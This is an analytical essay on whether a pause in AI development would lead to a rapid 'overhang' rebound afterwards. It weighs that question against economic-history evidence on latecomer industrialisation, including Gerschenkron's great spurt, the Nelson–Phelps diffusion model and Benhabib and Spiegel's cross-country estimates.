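# The advantage of backwardness: what latecomer catch-up suggests about AI development after a pause

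## What is an overhang, and why compare a pause with late industrialisation?

In debates on AI policy, an overhang is the difference between the capability AI systems have reached and the capability that available chips and ideas would quickly allow if restrictions ended. The term usually appears in arguments against a pause, meaning a deliberate halt to advances in AI capability by one developer, one country or all of them. Critics fear that unused chips and ideas would pile up during a pause and that development would leap forward when it ended. Economic historians have studied related leaps by countries that industrialised late and firms that entered an industry late. Some of these latecomers advanced much faster than the leaders ever did, because they could adopt what others had already worked out.

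Critics raised the objection against an open letter of March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sets out the critics' reasoning that the world would be more or less where it started after the six months, but worse off, and lists the compute overhang as the first reason.

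Compute is the main input of an AI developer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowed AI development, describes it as specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The word also covers the calculation they deliver. AI systems improve when developers use more compute or find better methods. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a result that took 100 units of compute last year takes 50 this year, a developer with the same chips has in effect twice as many. A ban on training large models would not stop chip makers, and it would not entirely stop people from thinking about methods. Their continued work is the source of the supposed store of progress.

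### The five-year ban

In December 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future course of AI, published Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which presents the objection as a thought experiment. Suppose a policy banned all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then ended completely. Hardware would keep improving during the ban. As soon as the ban ended, developers could train new systems with far more compute than anyone had been able to use before it. Capability would then grow extremely fast, or perhaps jump, until it returned to its previous trend.

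Heninger's worry was about safety. Researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to one level of capability before the next one arrived. If people knew in advance that such a rebound would follow, he reasoned, it might be better not to pause at all. (He doubted that it would follow, after a search through other technologies turned up no good precedent.)

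More than chips could accumulate during a pause. A reader who commented on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* expected engineers to spend the pause designing chips solely for AI, building realistic test environments and writing standard software that lets any model control a robot, all of which would take effect at once when the pause ended. The same reader conceded that after a pause from 2030 to 2035, AI would still be less advanced in 2040 than it would have been without one. So even someone who strongly believes in the rebound need not think that a pause makes any level of capability arrive earlier. Their objection is that the later levels would arrive too close together.

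Some restrictions would produce no such rush. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly (or developers find a way round it) and progress can largely return to where it would have been. A ceiling that a government raised a little each year would fail the first condition. He also excluded policies that raise the cost of compute or slow the spread of ideas, since these reduce what a developer could use afterwards.

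Stein-Perlman suggested measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. According to a figure that Gan cites, the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Five more years at that pace would bring ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. This probably overestimates the overhang after a five-year ban, because part of the past growth came from rising budgets, and companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips.

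### Two models of a restart

Stein-Perlman offered two simplified models of what happens after the ban ends. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and developers return to it once the restriction is gone. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause delays every later milestone by five years. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two but said he did not know where.

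The models rest on different assumptions about what capability depends on. If it depends mostly on inputs that keep improving during a pause, such as cheaper chips, developers can rejoin the curve afterwards. If it depends mostly on what developers learn by building one frontier model after another, a pause stops that learning and no overhang builds up. To distinguish the two cases, Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had carried out a training run of the same size in 2018. "Hardly weaker" favours the return to the curve. "Much weaker" means that most of GPT-4's capability came from five years of accumulated method, and the effect of a pause then depends on how much of that method people could have worked out without large training runs.

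An example shows how much the models differ. In it, a ban lasts five years and any rebound takes the next two. Capability is measured in years of ordinary progress, starting from zero when the ban begins, so without a ban it would reach 7 at the end of year 7.

| After a five-year ban | Progress in years 6 and 7 | Years of ordinary progress per year | Level at the end of year 7 | Years behind the no-ban path |
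|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return to the old curve | 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Partial return | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Old rate resumes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Slower restart | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

The second row covers a range of paths. A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one in which progress gradually and partially catches up with the earlier trend. On such a path, development is faster than usual for a while and then returns to its usual rate, but some of the delay is permanent. The last row fits neither of Stein-Perlman's models. The table includes it because Heninger thought a similar or slower rate was more likely, since investors and skilled people may leave a field during a ban, and skilled people take longer to return.

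If a pause lasts P years and developers recover a fraction f of the lost progress over C years, they advance during those C years at 1 + fP/C times the ordinary rate. A full recovery from a five-year pause means six times the ordinary rate if it takes one year, but only twice the ordinary rate if it takes five. The safety objection is about this speed, which the claim that developers would "return to the curve" does not specify.

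In the first row of the table, the climb from level 3 to level 6 takes about ten months instead of three years, although level 6 arrives about eight months later than it would have without a ban. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on when safety work gets done. The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* traces one version of the objection to two claims: that most progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) will come from studying models close to superhuman level, and that the rebound would be far faster than steady progress. Someone who rejects the first claim can accept a large rebound and still favour a pause, because the five years of the ban would have been useful for alignment work.

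There are reasons to doubt the top row. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. AI progress also leads to further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, recruits, user data and tools that speed up research, and a pause interrupts these loops. The research tools have become more important since he wrote. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The effect on catch-up is probably mixed, because a pause would withhold the better research tools that newer models would have supplied, but the same loop would restart afterwards with more chips.

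No one knows exactly where the pre-pause trend would have led, either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, the date a simple extrapolation gives, to around 2035. A developer that resumed work in the early 2030s might therefore have less catching up to do than past growth rates suggest.

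The choice of model also determines how much of its lead a laboratory loses by pausing alone. If it returns fully to the curve, it soon regains its lead, but if it only resumes its old rate, the lead shrinks by the length of the pause. Two common objections to pausing, that it gives up a lead and that it leads to a dangerous leap, are therefore in tension. A critic who presses both at full strength needs to explain how the leap would happen without restoring the lead.

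These questions became practical in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits that developers would not cross before reaching a safety milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Others want far longer halts. Nautilus covered a plan by a group of academics for a stop of about ten years. Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, as Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

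### How to measure catch-up

The frontier is the best technology or capability that anyone has reached by a given date. A latecomer is a country, firm or laboratory that starts or resumes behind the frontier, and the gap is the distance between the two. In a worldwide pause nobody would be ahead, so the gap is instead the distance between a developer's current level and the level its available inputs would allow.

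Catch-up means progress faster than the frontier's, which narrows the gap. The speed ratio is the latecomer's rate of progress divided by the frontier's ordinary rate. If a latecomer's income per head grows 8 percent a year while the frontier's grows 2 percent, the speed ratio is 4, and the latecomer makes four years of ordinary progress in one year. If it starts with a quarter of the frontier's income per head, it draws level after about 24 years. Its income per head has by then multiplied about sixfold, which would take the frontier about 94 years at 2 percent. This assumes the ratio stays at 4 throughout, but it may well fall as the gap narrows and less remains to copy. After a worldwide AI pause, the natural baseline is the rate of progress before the pause, and the third column of the table above gives speed ratios on that basis.

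A gap can also be measured in time. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how many months the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped advancing, and it can be much longer. In Gan's scenario, which is based on judgments, not measurements, the leader has a raw lead of six months, but the follower needs twelve months to catch up. Most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, the spread of existing know-how, which weakens as the gap closes.

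### Why economic history

The ideal evidence on overhangs would come from a technology with an input like training compute that grew steadily until some outside cause stopped the technology for a few years. Stein-Perlman described such a case and doubted that a great example exists. Late industrialisation matches less closely but is much better documented. Many countries have started far below the frontier, at different dates and distances, and economists have decades of output estimates for them, so we can estimate how fast the quick ones grew and for how long. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron did much to popularise the idea that a late start can be an advantage.

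A late industrialiser and an AI developer emerging from a pause start from similar positions. A country whose weavers work by hand while foreign firms sell power looms produces less than existing knowledge would allow. So would an AI developer confined to old models while better chips came on the market. Both can advance for a time by using what already exists, which should be faster than inventing it.

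Catching up requires what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, institutions and organisation needed to use existing know-how. Many countries that were far behind have had too little of it to catch up at all. Looking only at the famous successes would make a rebound seem almost automatic, so the evidence should also include countries that stalled. An AI developer that had lost its engineers during a long ban might resemble those countries more than the successes.

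The comparison is weakest for a worldwide pause. A late industrialiser buys machines that already run in factories elsewhere. After a worldwide pause, developers would have better chips and some untested ideas, but no next-generation models to copy, because nobody would have trained any. A pause by one country or company is closer to the historical case, because rivals would have kept developing AI and the latecomer could learn from them.

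We need to learn from the historical record what determines how fast latecomers catch up and where they stop. In the formula above, C is the number of years a recovery takes and f is the share of lost progress it regains. If latecomers typically closed most of a gap in a small fraction of the time it had taken to open, the fear of a sudden rush after a pause would have solid historical support. If they needed decades or stopped halfway, a five-year ban would look much more like a simple delay.

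## What did Gerschenkron claim, and did later industrialisers grow faster?

The idea that a late start can help a country is older than Gerschenkron. The American economist Thorstein Veblen used it in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915) to explain Germany's rapid industrialisation. He argued that a technology can pass from one community to another without the customs and beliefs that surrounded it at home, so Germany could adopt English machinery without adopting English habits. According to *Veblen and the origin of the catching-up hypothesis*, the modern theory of catch-up starts with him.

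In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, the revolutionary leader Leon Trotsky wrote of a "privilege of historic backwardness". He argued that a country that develops later can adopt what others already have and skip the intermediate steps, just as people who acquire rifles give up their bows at once. He thought that backwardness had helped Germany and the United States to overtake England. But how many steps a country can skip depends on its economic and cultural capacities, and borrowing can even entrench its backwardness. Peter the Great strengthened serfdom by bringing Western military and industrial techniques to Russia. European loans and weapons later propped up the tsarist government, which held back the country's development.

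### From a backlog to a spurt

Gerschenkron knew Russia first-hand. He was born in Odessa in 1904, fled with his father in 1920, studied in Vienna and became a professor at Harvard in 1948, according to Fishlow's review essay *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003). He set out his thesis in an essay of the early 1950s and reprinted it in 1962 as the opening chapter of a book with the same title. Earlier writers had used "economic backwardness" to mean underdevelopment, a usage that The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *Backwardness* dates to John Stuart Mill in the 1850s. Gerschenkron used the word in a relative sense, in which a country becomes backward when another moves ahead of it, even if nothing at home has changed.

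Gerschenkron (1962) opened his essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* with Marx's claim that the more industrialised country shows the less developed one its own future. He called this a half-truth. Germany broadly followed England's path, but a backward country may develop differently because it is backward, and one of the differences is speed. He limited this claim to "a number of important historical instances" and to what happened once a backward country had begun to industrialise, and he did not claim that every backward country would begin.

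Gerschenkron argued that the longer a country goes without industrialising, the more it stands to gain from doing so, because inventors elsewhere keep adding machines and processes that it could buy or copy. According to *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (Lin, 2016), he also thought latecomers benefit because they can install the newest technology without resistance from people who use an older one.

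A growing backlog produces what Gerschenkron called tension. In passages quoted in *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness* (St John, 2021), he contrasted the promise of industrial development with the actual state of the economy and the obstacles in its way. In Russia, the obstacles included unproductive agriculture, a mostly illiterate population, and many factory workers who came to town only to earn money to take back to their villages. Such obstacles can outweigh the benefits of industrialising for a long time, but the benefits rise as the frontier moves further ahead, and eventually they become large enough to overcome the obstacles.

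Gerschenkron thought that industry had to begin on a large scale, because industries depend on one another and much of their equipment comes only in large units. A railway, for example, needs steel, coal and engineering works, and each of these needs customers such as a railway. He therefore expected growth to jump, rather than rise gradually, once the obstacles gave way, and he called the jump a "great spurt". The term applies to manufacturing and mining, not to national income. St John describes a typical spurt as a rise in industrial growth from 1 or 2 percent a year to 4, 5, 6 percent or more. The spurt shows up as a kink on a graph of industrial output, and Gerschenkron expected a sharper kink in a more backward country.

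### Six propositions and the idea of substitution

In the postscript to the 1962 book Gerschenkron condensed his findings into six propositions, which Lin reproduces. The more backward a country was when it began to industrialise,

1. the more likely it was to begin with a sudden great spurt, in which manufacturing output grew at a relatively high rate;
2. the more it favoured large plants and large firms;
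3. the more it favoured producers' goods, such as steel and machinery, over consumers' goods, such as cloth;
4. the more heavily industrialisation pressed on the population's consumption;
5. the larger the part that special institutions played in supplying capital and guiding entrepreneurs, and the more coercive and comprehensive those institutions were;
6. the less likely agriculture was to give industry a growing market through rising productivity on the farms.

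Only the first claim concerns speed. The others describe the form industrialisation took and the burden it placed on the population, and most of them follow from an idea about prerequisites.

Gerschenkron argued that a country could industrialise without the conditions that historians thought had made Britain's industrial revolution possible, among them private capital, a workforce used to wages, capable entrepreneurs and productive farms. It could find substitutes, and a more backward country needed more of them. British manufacturers could draw on private funds and reinvest their profits. German firms needed more capital at the start, so the large investment banks lent it to them and helped run them. In Russia the banks were too weak to do this, so in the 1890s the state supported industry with subsidies, government orders and projects such as the Trans-Siberian railway.

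He explained the machinery and the large plants in the same way. Peasant labour was plentiful and cheap, but few peasants had the skills and discipline for factory work, so Russian firms bought machines instead. Competent managers were scarce too, and a large plant let a few of them direct a lot of production. Countries could later drop some of their substitutes. German firms came to rely less on banks as they grew richer. By Russia's second surge, between 1906 and 1914, industrialisation had created some of the conditions the country had lacked at the start, and banks took over part of the state's role. Gerschenkron called this a "Germanization" of Russian industrial growth.

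A backlog does not start a big spurt by itself. Such a spurt "requires a big effort", Gerschenkron wrote, and the state, the banks or both must be willing to make it. In Bulgaria no spurt occurred. He considered Austria a failure and eventually wrote a book about it, *An Economic Spurt That Failed*. In lectures published in 1970, he described an Austrian state that had grown suspicious of economic progress and thought railways would spread revolution. Rulers may leave a wide gap open, despite the potential gains, if they fear the consequences of closing it. Economists still recognise both the potential gains and the obstacles. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) write in *Technology and Economic Development* that firms behind the frontier can adopt its techniques quickly, but weak education, poor management and scarce credit slow them down.

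The overhang argument has the same structure, with the ban as the obstacle. The release is easier to explain after a pause than it was in Russia, because governments would lift the ban on a particular day and some companies would presumably be eager to resume. But the restart could still be weak if the field had lost investors and skilled people, which Heninger thought possible.

### How fast were the spurts?

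Gerschenkron ranked five continental countries by their backwardness in the mid-nineteenth century, from least to most: France, Germany, Austria, Italy and Russia. St John gives growth rates for three of them and for Britain. Trotsky adds that Russia's industrial output roughly doubled between the 1905 revolution and the First World War. The last column of the table shows each rate divided by 2.5 percent, the middle of the British range.

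| Country and period | Industrial growth per year | Years to double | Ratio to 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, industrial revolution | 2–3% | 23–35 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Germany, spurt | about 6% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Italy, 1896–1908 | 6.7% | 11 | 2.7 |
| Russia, 1890s | about 8% | 9 | 3.2 |
| Russia, 1905–1914 | about 8% | 9 | 3.2 |

On these figures, the later industrialisers grew two to three times faster. Italian industrial output multiplied by about 2.2 in twelve years, which would take about 32 years at 2.5 percent a year. Russia grew by a similar amount in the 1890s alone. These ratios compare the countries' growth with Britain's during its own industrial revolution. A true speed ratio would use the frontier's growth in the same years.

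The spurts also covered only part of each economy. On the eve of the First World War, after two surges, Russia's national income per head was still an eighth to a tenth of the American level, according to Trotsky, and four-fifths of its working population farmed. If industry makes up a fifth of an economy and grows by 8 percent a year while everything else grows by 1.5 percent, the whole economy grows by only 2.8 percent. A country can therefore catch up very slowly overall even when the sector that can most easily borrow technology grows fast.

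Italy's figure comes from an index of industrial output for 1881–1913 that Gerschenkron built himself. He thought 6.7 percent modest for such a backward country and gave two reasons for it. The government had favoured textiles and iron over mechanical engineering, although Italy had little coal for making iron. It had also promoted railway building in the 1880s, too early for the railways to stimulate the spurt. Both reasons are plausible, but he proposed them after he had the result, and a claim is hard to refute if disappointing figures can be explained so easily. Italy's rate may not even have needed explaining, since it lies between those of Germany and Russia, where his ranking would put it. Austria, which he ranked between Germany and Italy, is harder to reconcile with his claim because its spurt failed.

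All these growth rates depend on how historians combine many products into one index. In a 1951 study of Soviet machinery, Gerschenkron himself found that an index weighted by 1926–27 prices greatly overstated growth. Output often grows fastest for products that are scarce and expensive at the start, and early prices give those products a large weight. The British rate is also sensitive to weighting, because cotton output grew by about 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815 while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. After revising the weights, the economic historian Knick Harley estimated British industrial growth at only 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year for the period. Russia's 8 percent a year in the 1890s is about 5 times Harley's estimate, compared with 3.2 times the unrevised British rate.

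### Did backwardness cause the speed?

A few growth rates in the expected order do not prove that backwardness caused faster growth. Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first quantitative test of the thesis. He ranked countries by their backwardness just before the spurt and by features of their development over the following one or two decades, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. His measure, Spearman's coefficient, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. He left out England, which industrialised first and so had nobody to follow, but kept France, although it may never have had a spurt. He lacked the data to test the propositions about consumption and plant size.

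Measuring backwardness was the hardest part. Gerschenkron had never defined it in a way that others could calculate, and he doubted that income per head was a good measure. Barsby tried comparing countries with England and also looked at how late each country's spurt began. The two methods ranked the countries almost identically, which suggests that the choice between them matters little, but does not show that either one measures the tension between what a country does and what it could do.

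Two of his correlations complicate the thesis. The first, −0.89, is between lateness and manufacturing output per head at the start of the spurt. Late starters had less industry, and a small industry can easily show a high percentage growth rate. A country that makes 10 units of manufactures and adds one in a year grows by 10 percent, whereas a country that makes 50 and adds two grows by 4 percent. St John points out that Gerschenkron believed a larger backlog also made the growth itself more forceful. That may be true, but countries with a large backlog usually also had little industry. The coefficients and their significance levels are consistent with a sample of just six countries, which is too few to separate the two explanations.

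His other correlation, 0.94, is between lateness and the share of producers' goods in manufacturing when the spurt began. Late starters already had the higher share at the outset, so the spurt cannot have produced it, and the correlation supports the third proposition less than it first appears to. Barsby noted that a large producers' goods sector could count as a prerequisite that these countries met unusually well, because it meant that they already had capital equipment. If so, they were less deprived than we would expect if backwardness means lacking prerequisites.

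A measured spurt may also be partly the upswing of a business cycle. Suppose industrial output has a trend growth rate of 4 percent a year. If a historian measures from a slump, when output is 10 percent below trend, to a boom twelve years later, when it is 10 percent above, the measured growth rate will be about 5.8 percent a year. Nearly a third of that rate comes from the choice of dates. Gerschenkron tried to exclude such cases by requiring growth to stay rapid during an international recession. Barsby found this condition easy to meet, because brief recessions came every few years.

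Statistical models handle the problem better. In *Trends and Cycles in British Industrial Production, 1700–1913*, Crafts, Leybourne and Mills (1989) constructed a new index for Britain and split it into a trend and a cycle with a structural time-series model. Such models let the trend's growth rate change over time, so a spurt should appear as a lasting rise in that rate, while a boom should appear mostly in the cycle. The same three economists studied European industry in *Measurement of trend growth in European industrial output before 1914* (1990). An average such as Italy's 6.7 percent cannot establish a spurt by itself, because it does not separate a change in trend from a recovery that happened to fall within the period measured.

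The tests also share a selection problem. Lateness can be measured only for countries that eventually had a spurt, because the others have no starting date. Any test that relies on lateness therefore drops the backward countries that never took off, which are the cases most likely to contradict the thesis. Ireland could be one of them. *An Annual Index of Irish Industrial Production, 1800-1921* (Kenny, Lennard and O'Rourke, 2020) estimates that Irish industrial output grew by 1.8 percent a year between 1800 and the First World War. Ireland was in a political union with Great Britain throughout, and few places can have had easier access to British machines and capital. Its population fell sharply after the Famine of the 1840s, so output per head rose faster than total output, but growth was still far below the rates in Germany or Russia.

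### Which propositions survive?

Fishlow, an economist at Columbia University, admires Gerschenkron's model because it is explicit enough to test and predicts different paths for countries with different starting points. But he notes that it does not fit even European history in every detail and needs larger amendments for other continents. He also thinks Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the groups that compete to control an interventionist state. Gerschenkron had studied Austria's failure, but failure never became central to his theory. Fishlow adds that an advantage in one historical setting can easily become a disadvantage in another.

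St John is harsher. He accepts the model as a useful guide to a handful of European cases but denies that it explains them. If a spurt begins when rulers or bankers decide to start one, the theory comes close to the claim that countries industrialise when powerful people want them to. He finds substitution just as vague, because Gerschenkron did not say who identifies the missing factor and chooses a replacement, or how they do it. Some of the substitutes also look odd, since a large, sophisticated plant would seem to need more managerial skill, not less. He objects mainly that Gerschenkron defined backwardness by comparison with the conditions behind Britain's industrial revolution, which Gerschenkron had hardly studied and historians still disagree about.

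This last criticism weakens the theory of prerequisites more than the claim about speed, because one can rank countries by income or by the machines they use without knowing why Britain industrialised first. The theory's vagueness about what triggers a spurt is a bigger problem for anyone trying to make predictions. An observer in 1880 could have seen that both Austria and Russia had a large backlog, but could not have used the theory to predict which country was about to surge.

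Of the five propositions that do not concern speed, the one about special institutions best describes what happened. Even St John credits Gerschenkron with showing how important investment banks were in Germany and France, and the state in Russia. The proposition was less successful as a guide to policy. After 1945 many governments used similar methods to build heavy industry, and according to Lin they typically got a burst of investment-led growth followed by long stagnation and frequent crises. So such institutions may be able to start a spurt of growth but not sustain it.

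The proposition about large plants fits Russia very well. Trotsky reports that in 1914 enterprises with more than 1,000 workers employed 41.4 percent of Russian industrial workers, against 17.8 percent in the United States. He also writes that the Russian state took a larger share of the people's wealth than Western states did, and that peasant farming stayed at a seventeenth-century level until the revolution. Both observations agree with what Gerschenkron wrote about consumption and agriculture. But Gerschenkron drew his propositions partly from Russia, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Barsby's figures give some support to the proposition about producers' goods, although the pattern was there before the spurt.

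Among the European countries that did surge, the more backward ones seem to have grown faster, although small starting industries, business cycles and the choice of index weights may account for part of the difference. Gerschenkron's claim that more backward countries grow faster does not hold for backward countries in general. Bulgaria and Austria already counted against it in his own work, and Lin shows that most poor countries fell further behind during the twentieth century. Even for countries that surged, the claim predicts only the order of their growth rates, because Gerschenkron ranked countries and did not measure their distance from the frontier. It does not estimate how much faster a country should grow if its gap is twice as wide, or how quickly the advantage should fade as the gap closes.

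## How does a technology gap become a growth rate?

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) is mainly about education, but it proposes an equation that supplies the growth rates missing from Gerschenkron's thesis. Nelson and Phelps had noticed that American farmers with more schooling adopted new techniques earlier. An educated farmer could judge the advice in farm journals, while a less educated one sensibly waited until a friend had succeeded with the technique.

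In Nelson and Phelps's first model, managers adopted techniques some years after inventors had worked them out, and more education shortened the delay. Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied, because the delay stayed the same however profitable the unused techniques were, and a manager with more to gain should adopt them sooner. In their second model, adoption is therefore faster when the gap between available techniques and those in use is wider.

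### Closing a fixed share of the gap

Let A be the level of technology that a latecomer uses, and T the level it would use if know-how spread instantly. Each year the latecomer closes a fixed share φ (phi) of the distance between them:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

The left side is the annual increase in A. φ measures absorptive capacity, which Nelson and Phelps assumed rises with education. T grows at a constant rate g. Later economists applied the equation to countries by setting T to the leading country's level.

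Suppose φ is 0.05, g is 0.02, and the latecomer starts at a quarter of the frontier, with A at 25 and T at 100. The distance is 75, and the latecomer initially gains 5 percent of that, or 3.75, a year. That is 15 percent growth from a level of 25. The frontier grows at 2 percent, so the speed ratio at the start is 7.5.

To see what happens next, write a for the ratio A/T. The latecomer's growth rate is φ(1/a − 1) and the frontier's is g, so the ratio changes by

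da/dt = φ(1 − a) − ga = φ − (φ + g)a

The ratio stops changing when a equals φ/(φ + g), which here is 0.05/0.07, or 71 percent. At that level the latecomer adopts just enough each year to grow at 2 percent, like the frontier. The approach to it is exponential:

a(t) = a* + (a(0) − a*)e^(−(φ + g)t), where a* = φ/(φ + g)

The distance to the long-run ratio halves about every ten years. Growth drops to 5.3 percent after a decade and 3.3 percent after two. So the fastest part of the catch-up is short, even though absorptive capacity stays the same.

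The technology gap in the model can also be measured in years. If the frontier grows 2 percent a year, a country at a quarter of the frontier is where the leader was 69 years ago. After ten years of catch-up it is 36 years behind, and in the long run about 17. A better-educated country, with φ at 0.10, would settle at 83 percent of the frontier, about nine years behind.

### When one side stands still

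If the frontier stops moving (g = 0), the gap shrinks by the same share every year and halves every 14 years. The latecomer in the example still starts at 15 percent growth, and it reaches 62.5 percent of the frontier after 14 years, 81 percent after 28 and 90 percent after 40. It approaches T but never passes it, because the model doesn't include inventions by the latecomer. In Nelson and Phelps' model, education then affects only how fast a country catches up, because every country with some absorptive capacity approaches the same level.

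If the leader stops advancing, a follower can take longer to catch up than the number of years it was behind. A follower that has settled at 71 percent of the leader's level, 17 years behind, needs about 35 years to get within 5 percent of that level, because it has less to copy each year as the gap shrinks.

The opposite case is closer to a worldwide pause. Nelson and Phelps' T is a stock of known techniques, and it need not belong to a country that is ahead. Suppose nobody may adopt anything new for five years while T continues to grow at 2 percent. If the latecomer was at its long-run level of 71 percent of T when the ban began, its growth resumes at 2.7 percent, a speed ratio of about 1.4, and it takes ten years to close half of the extra gap the ban created. If φ is 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the latecomer starts from the correspondingly higher long-run level, growth resumes at 7.5 percent,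 the speed ratio is 3.7, and half of the extra gap closes in 16 months.

So the same five-year ban can produce a mild or a sharp acceleration, depending almost entirely on φ. In both cases the latecomer eventually returns to its old path, as in the first of Stein-Perlman's two models of a restart. But it returns because T grows by itself, which Nelson and Phelps listed as a simplifying assumption of their model. If the ban slowed T as well, the backlog would be smaller.

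### A ceiling on growth from borrowing

The equation becomes hard to believe for countries very far from the frontier. With φ at 0.05, a country at 1 percent of the frontier would start out growing at nearly 500 percent a year. No country has grown nearly that fast, and the poorest countries often grow slowly.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared Nelson and Phelps' equation, which they call exponential diffusion, with a logistic alternative. Leaving aside the latecomer's own inventions, the two growth rates are:

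- exponential: φ(T/A − 1)
- logistic: φ(1 − A/T)

The logistic rate equals the exponential rate multiplied by A/T, so a latecomer at a quarter of the frontier grows a quarter as fast under the logistic model as under the exponential one. In the example, its growth starts at 3.75 percent instead of 15. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that distant technologies may be hard to adopt, for instance because the leader's machines suit an economy with much more capital per worker.

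Benhabib and Spiegel derive both kinds of behaviour from a model in which a follower pays to copy each product, and copying becomes more expensive as the follower nears the leader. Growth has no upper limit if the cost falls towards zero for a country that is far behind, but it does have one if even the easiest product costs something to copy. The second assumption seems more realistic to firms that copy products and to governments, since even a simple factory needs engineers, managers and a site.

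| Year | Exponential: share of frontier | Exponential: growth | Logistic: share of frontier | Logistic: growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 15% | 25% | 3.75% |
| 10 | 48% | 5.3% | 29% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 60% | 3.3% | 34% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 66% | 2.6% | 38% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 70% | 2.1% | 46% | 2.7% |
| Long run | 71% | 2% | 60% | 2% |

The logistic latecomer grows more slowly for the first twenty years and slightly faster afterwards, because by then it has more left to copy. With φ at 0.05 and the frontier growing at 2 percent, it settles at 1 − g/φ, or 60 percent of the frontier, but needs more than a century to get close. Its growth from borrowing can never exceed φ, however far behind it starts, so the speed ratio cannot exceed 2.5.

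The ceiling also means that a latecomer can fall behind permanently. If φ is 0.01, borrowing adds less than 1 percent a year however large the gap, while the frontier grows at 2 percent. A country that invents nothing itself then falls further behind every year, and its technology level as a share of the frontier's tends to zero. In the exponential model, the same country would settle at a third of the frontier's level, because the widening gap would raise its growth rate until it reached 2 percent.

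Domestic innovation can make up the difference. Suppose the country with φ at 0.01 also raises its technology by 1.5 percent a year through its own innovation. It can then grow at up to 2.5 percent, and its technology settles at half the frontier level. Benhabib and Spiegel's general condition is that the latecomer's own rate of innovation plus φ must exceed the leader's rate. They assume that education raises both φ and the latecomer's rate of innovation.

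### What the country data show

Benhabib and Spiegel wrote growth from borrowing as (φ/s)(1 − (A/T)^s) so they could test which of the two forms fits the data better. The formula gives the logistic form when s is 1 and the exponential form when s is −1. Any positive s puts a ceiling on growth from borrowing, so a latecomer can fall behind permanently.

They estimated s for 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and treated the United States as the frontier. Absorptive capacity depended on the average years of schooling of adults over 25.

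Using schooling in 1960, they estimated s at 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether the equation included a constant term, with large standard errors of 1.4 and 1.9. Using average schooling over the period, the estimates were close to 1.2, and with controls for climate, trade policy and other country characteristics they ranged from 0.8 to 1.3. The exponential value of −1 is more than two standard errors below every estimate. The evidence that s is positive is weaker, because several estimates are not significantly different from zero. The data are therefore stronger evidence against Nelson and Phelps' exact equation than they are evidence that countries can fall behind forever.

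Benhabib and Spiegel also calculated how much schooling a country needed in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Their preferred estimate was 1.78 years, and their other estimates ranged from 1.29 to 2.75. The preferred version leaves out the constant term because their theory doesn't include one, although the constant was about five times its standard error when they included it.

They found 27 countries below the threshold, and 22 of these (81 percent) fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. Of the 56 other countries above the threshold, 29 (52 percent) also fell behind. This is a real difference, but it favors the logistic model much less strongly than their own summary implies. They write that 49 of the 84 countries grew faster than the United States, but in their list of growth rates only 32 did, and 51 grew more slowly.

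Some of those 29 cases do not contradict the model. Switzerland's productivity fell from 92 percent of the American level in 1960 to 73 percent in 1995, but the model predicts that a country that starts above its long-run ratio will drift down towards it, even with excellent schools. Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that they then used it to classify, so the 22 hits are not forecasts, and they say themselves that the exercise is not a formal test. Some of the misses were striking. Adults in Botswana averaged 1.46 years of schooling in 1960, yet the country's productivity grew by 3.2 percent a year, twice the American rate.

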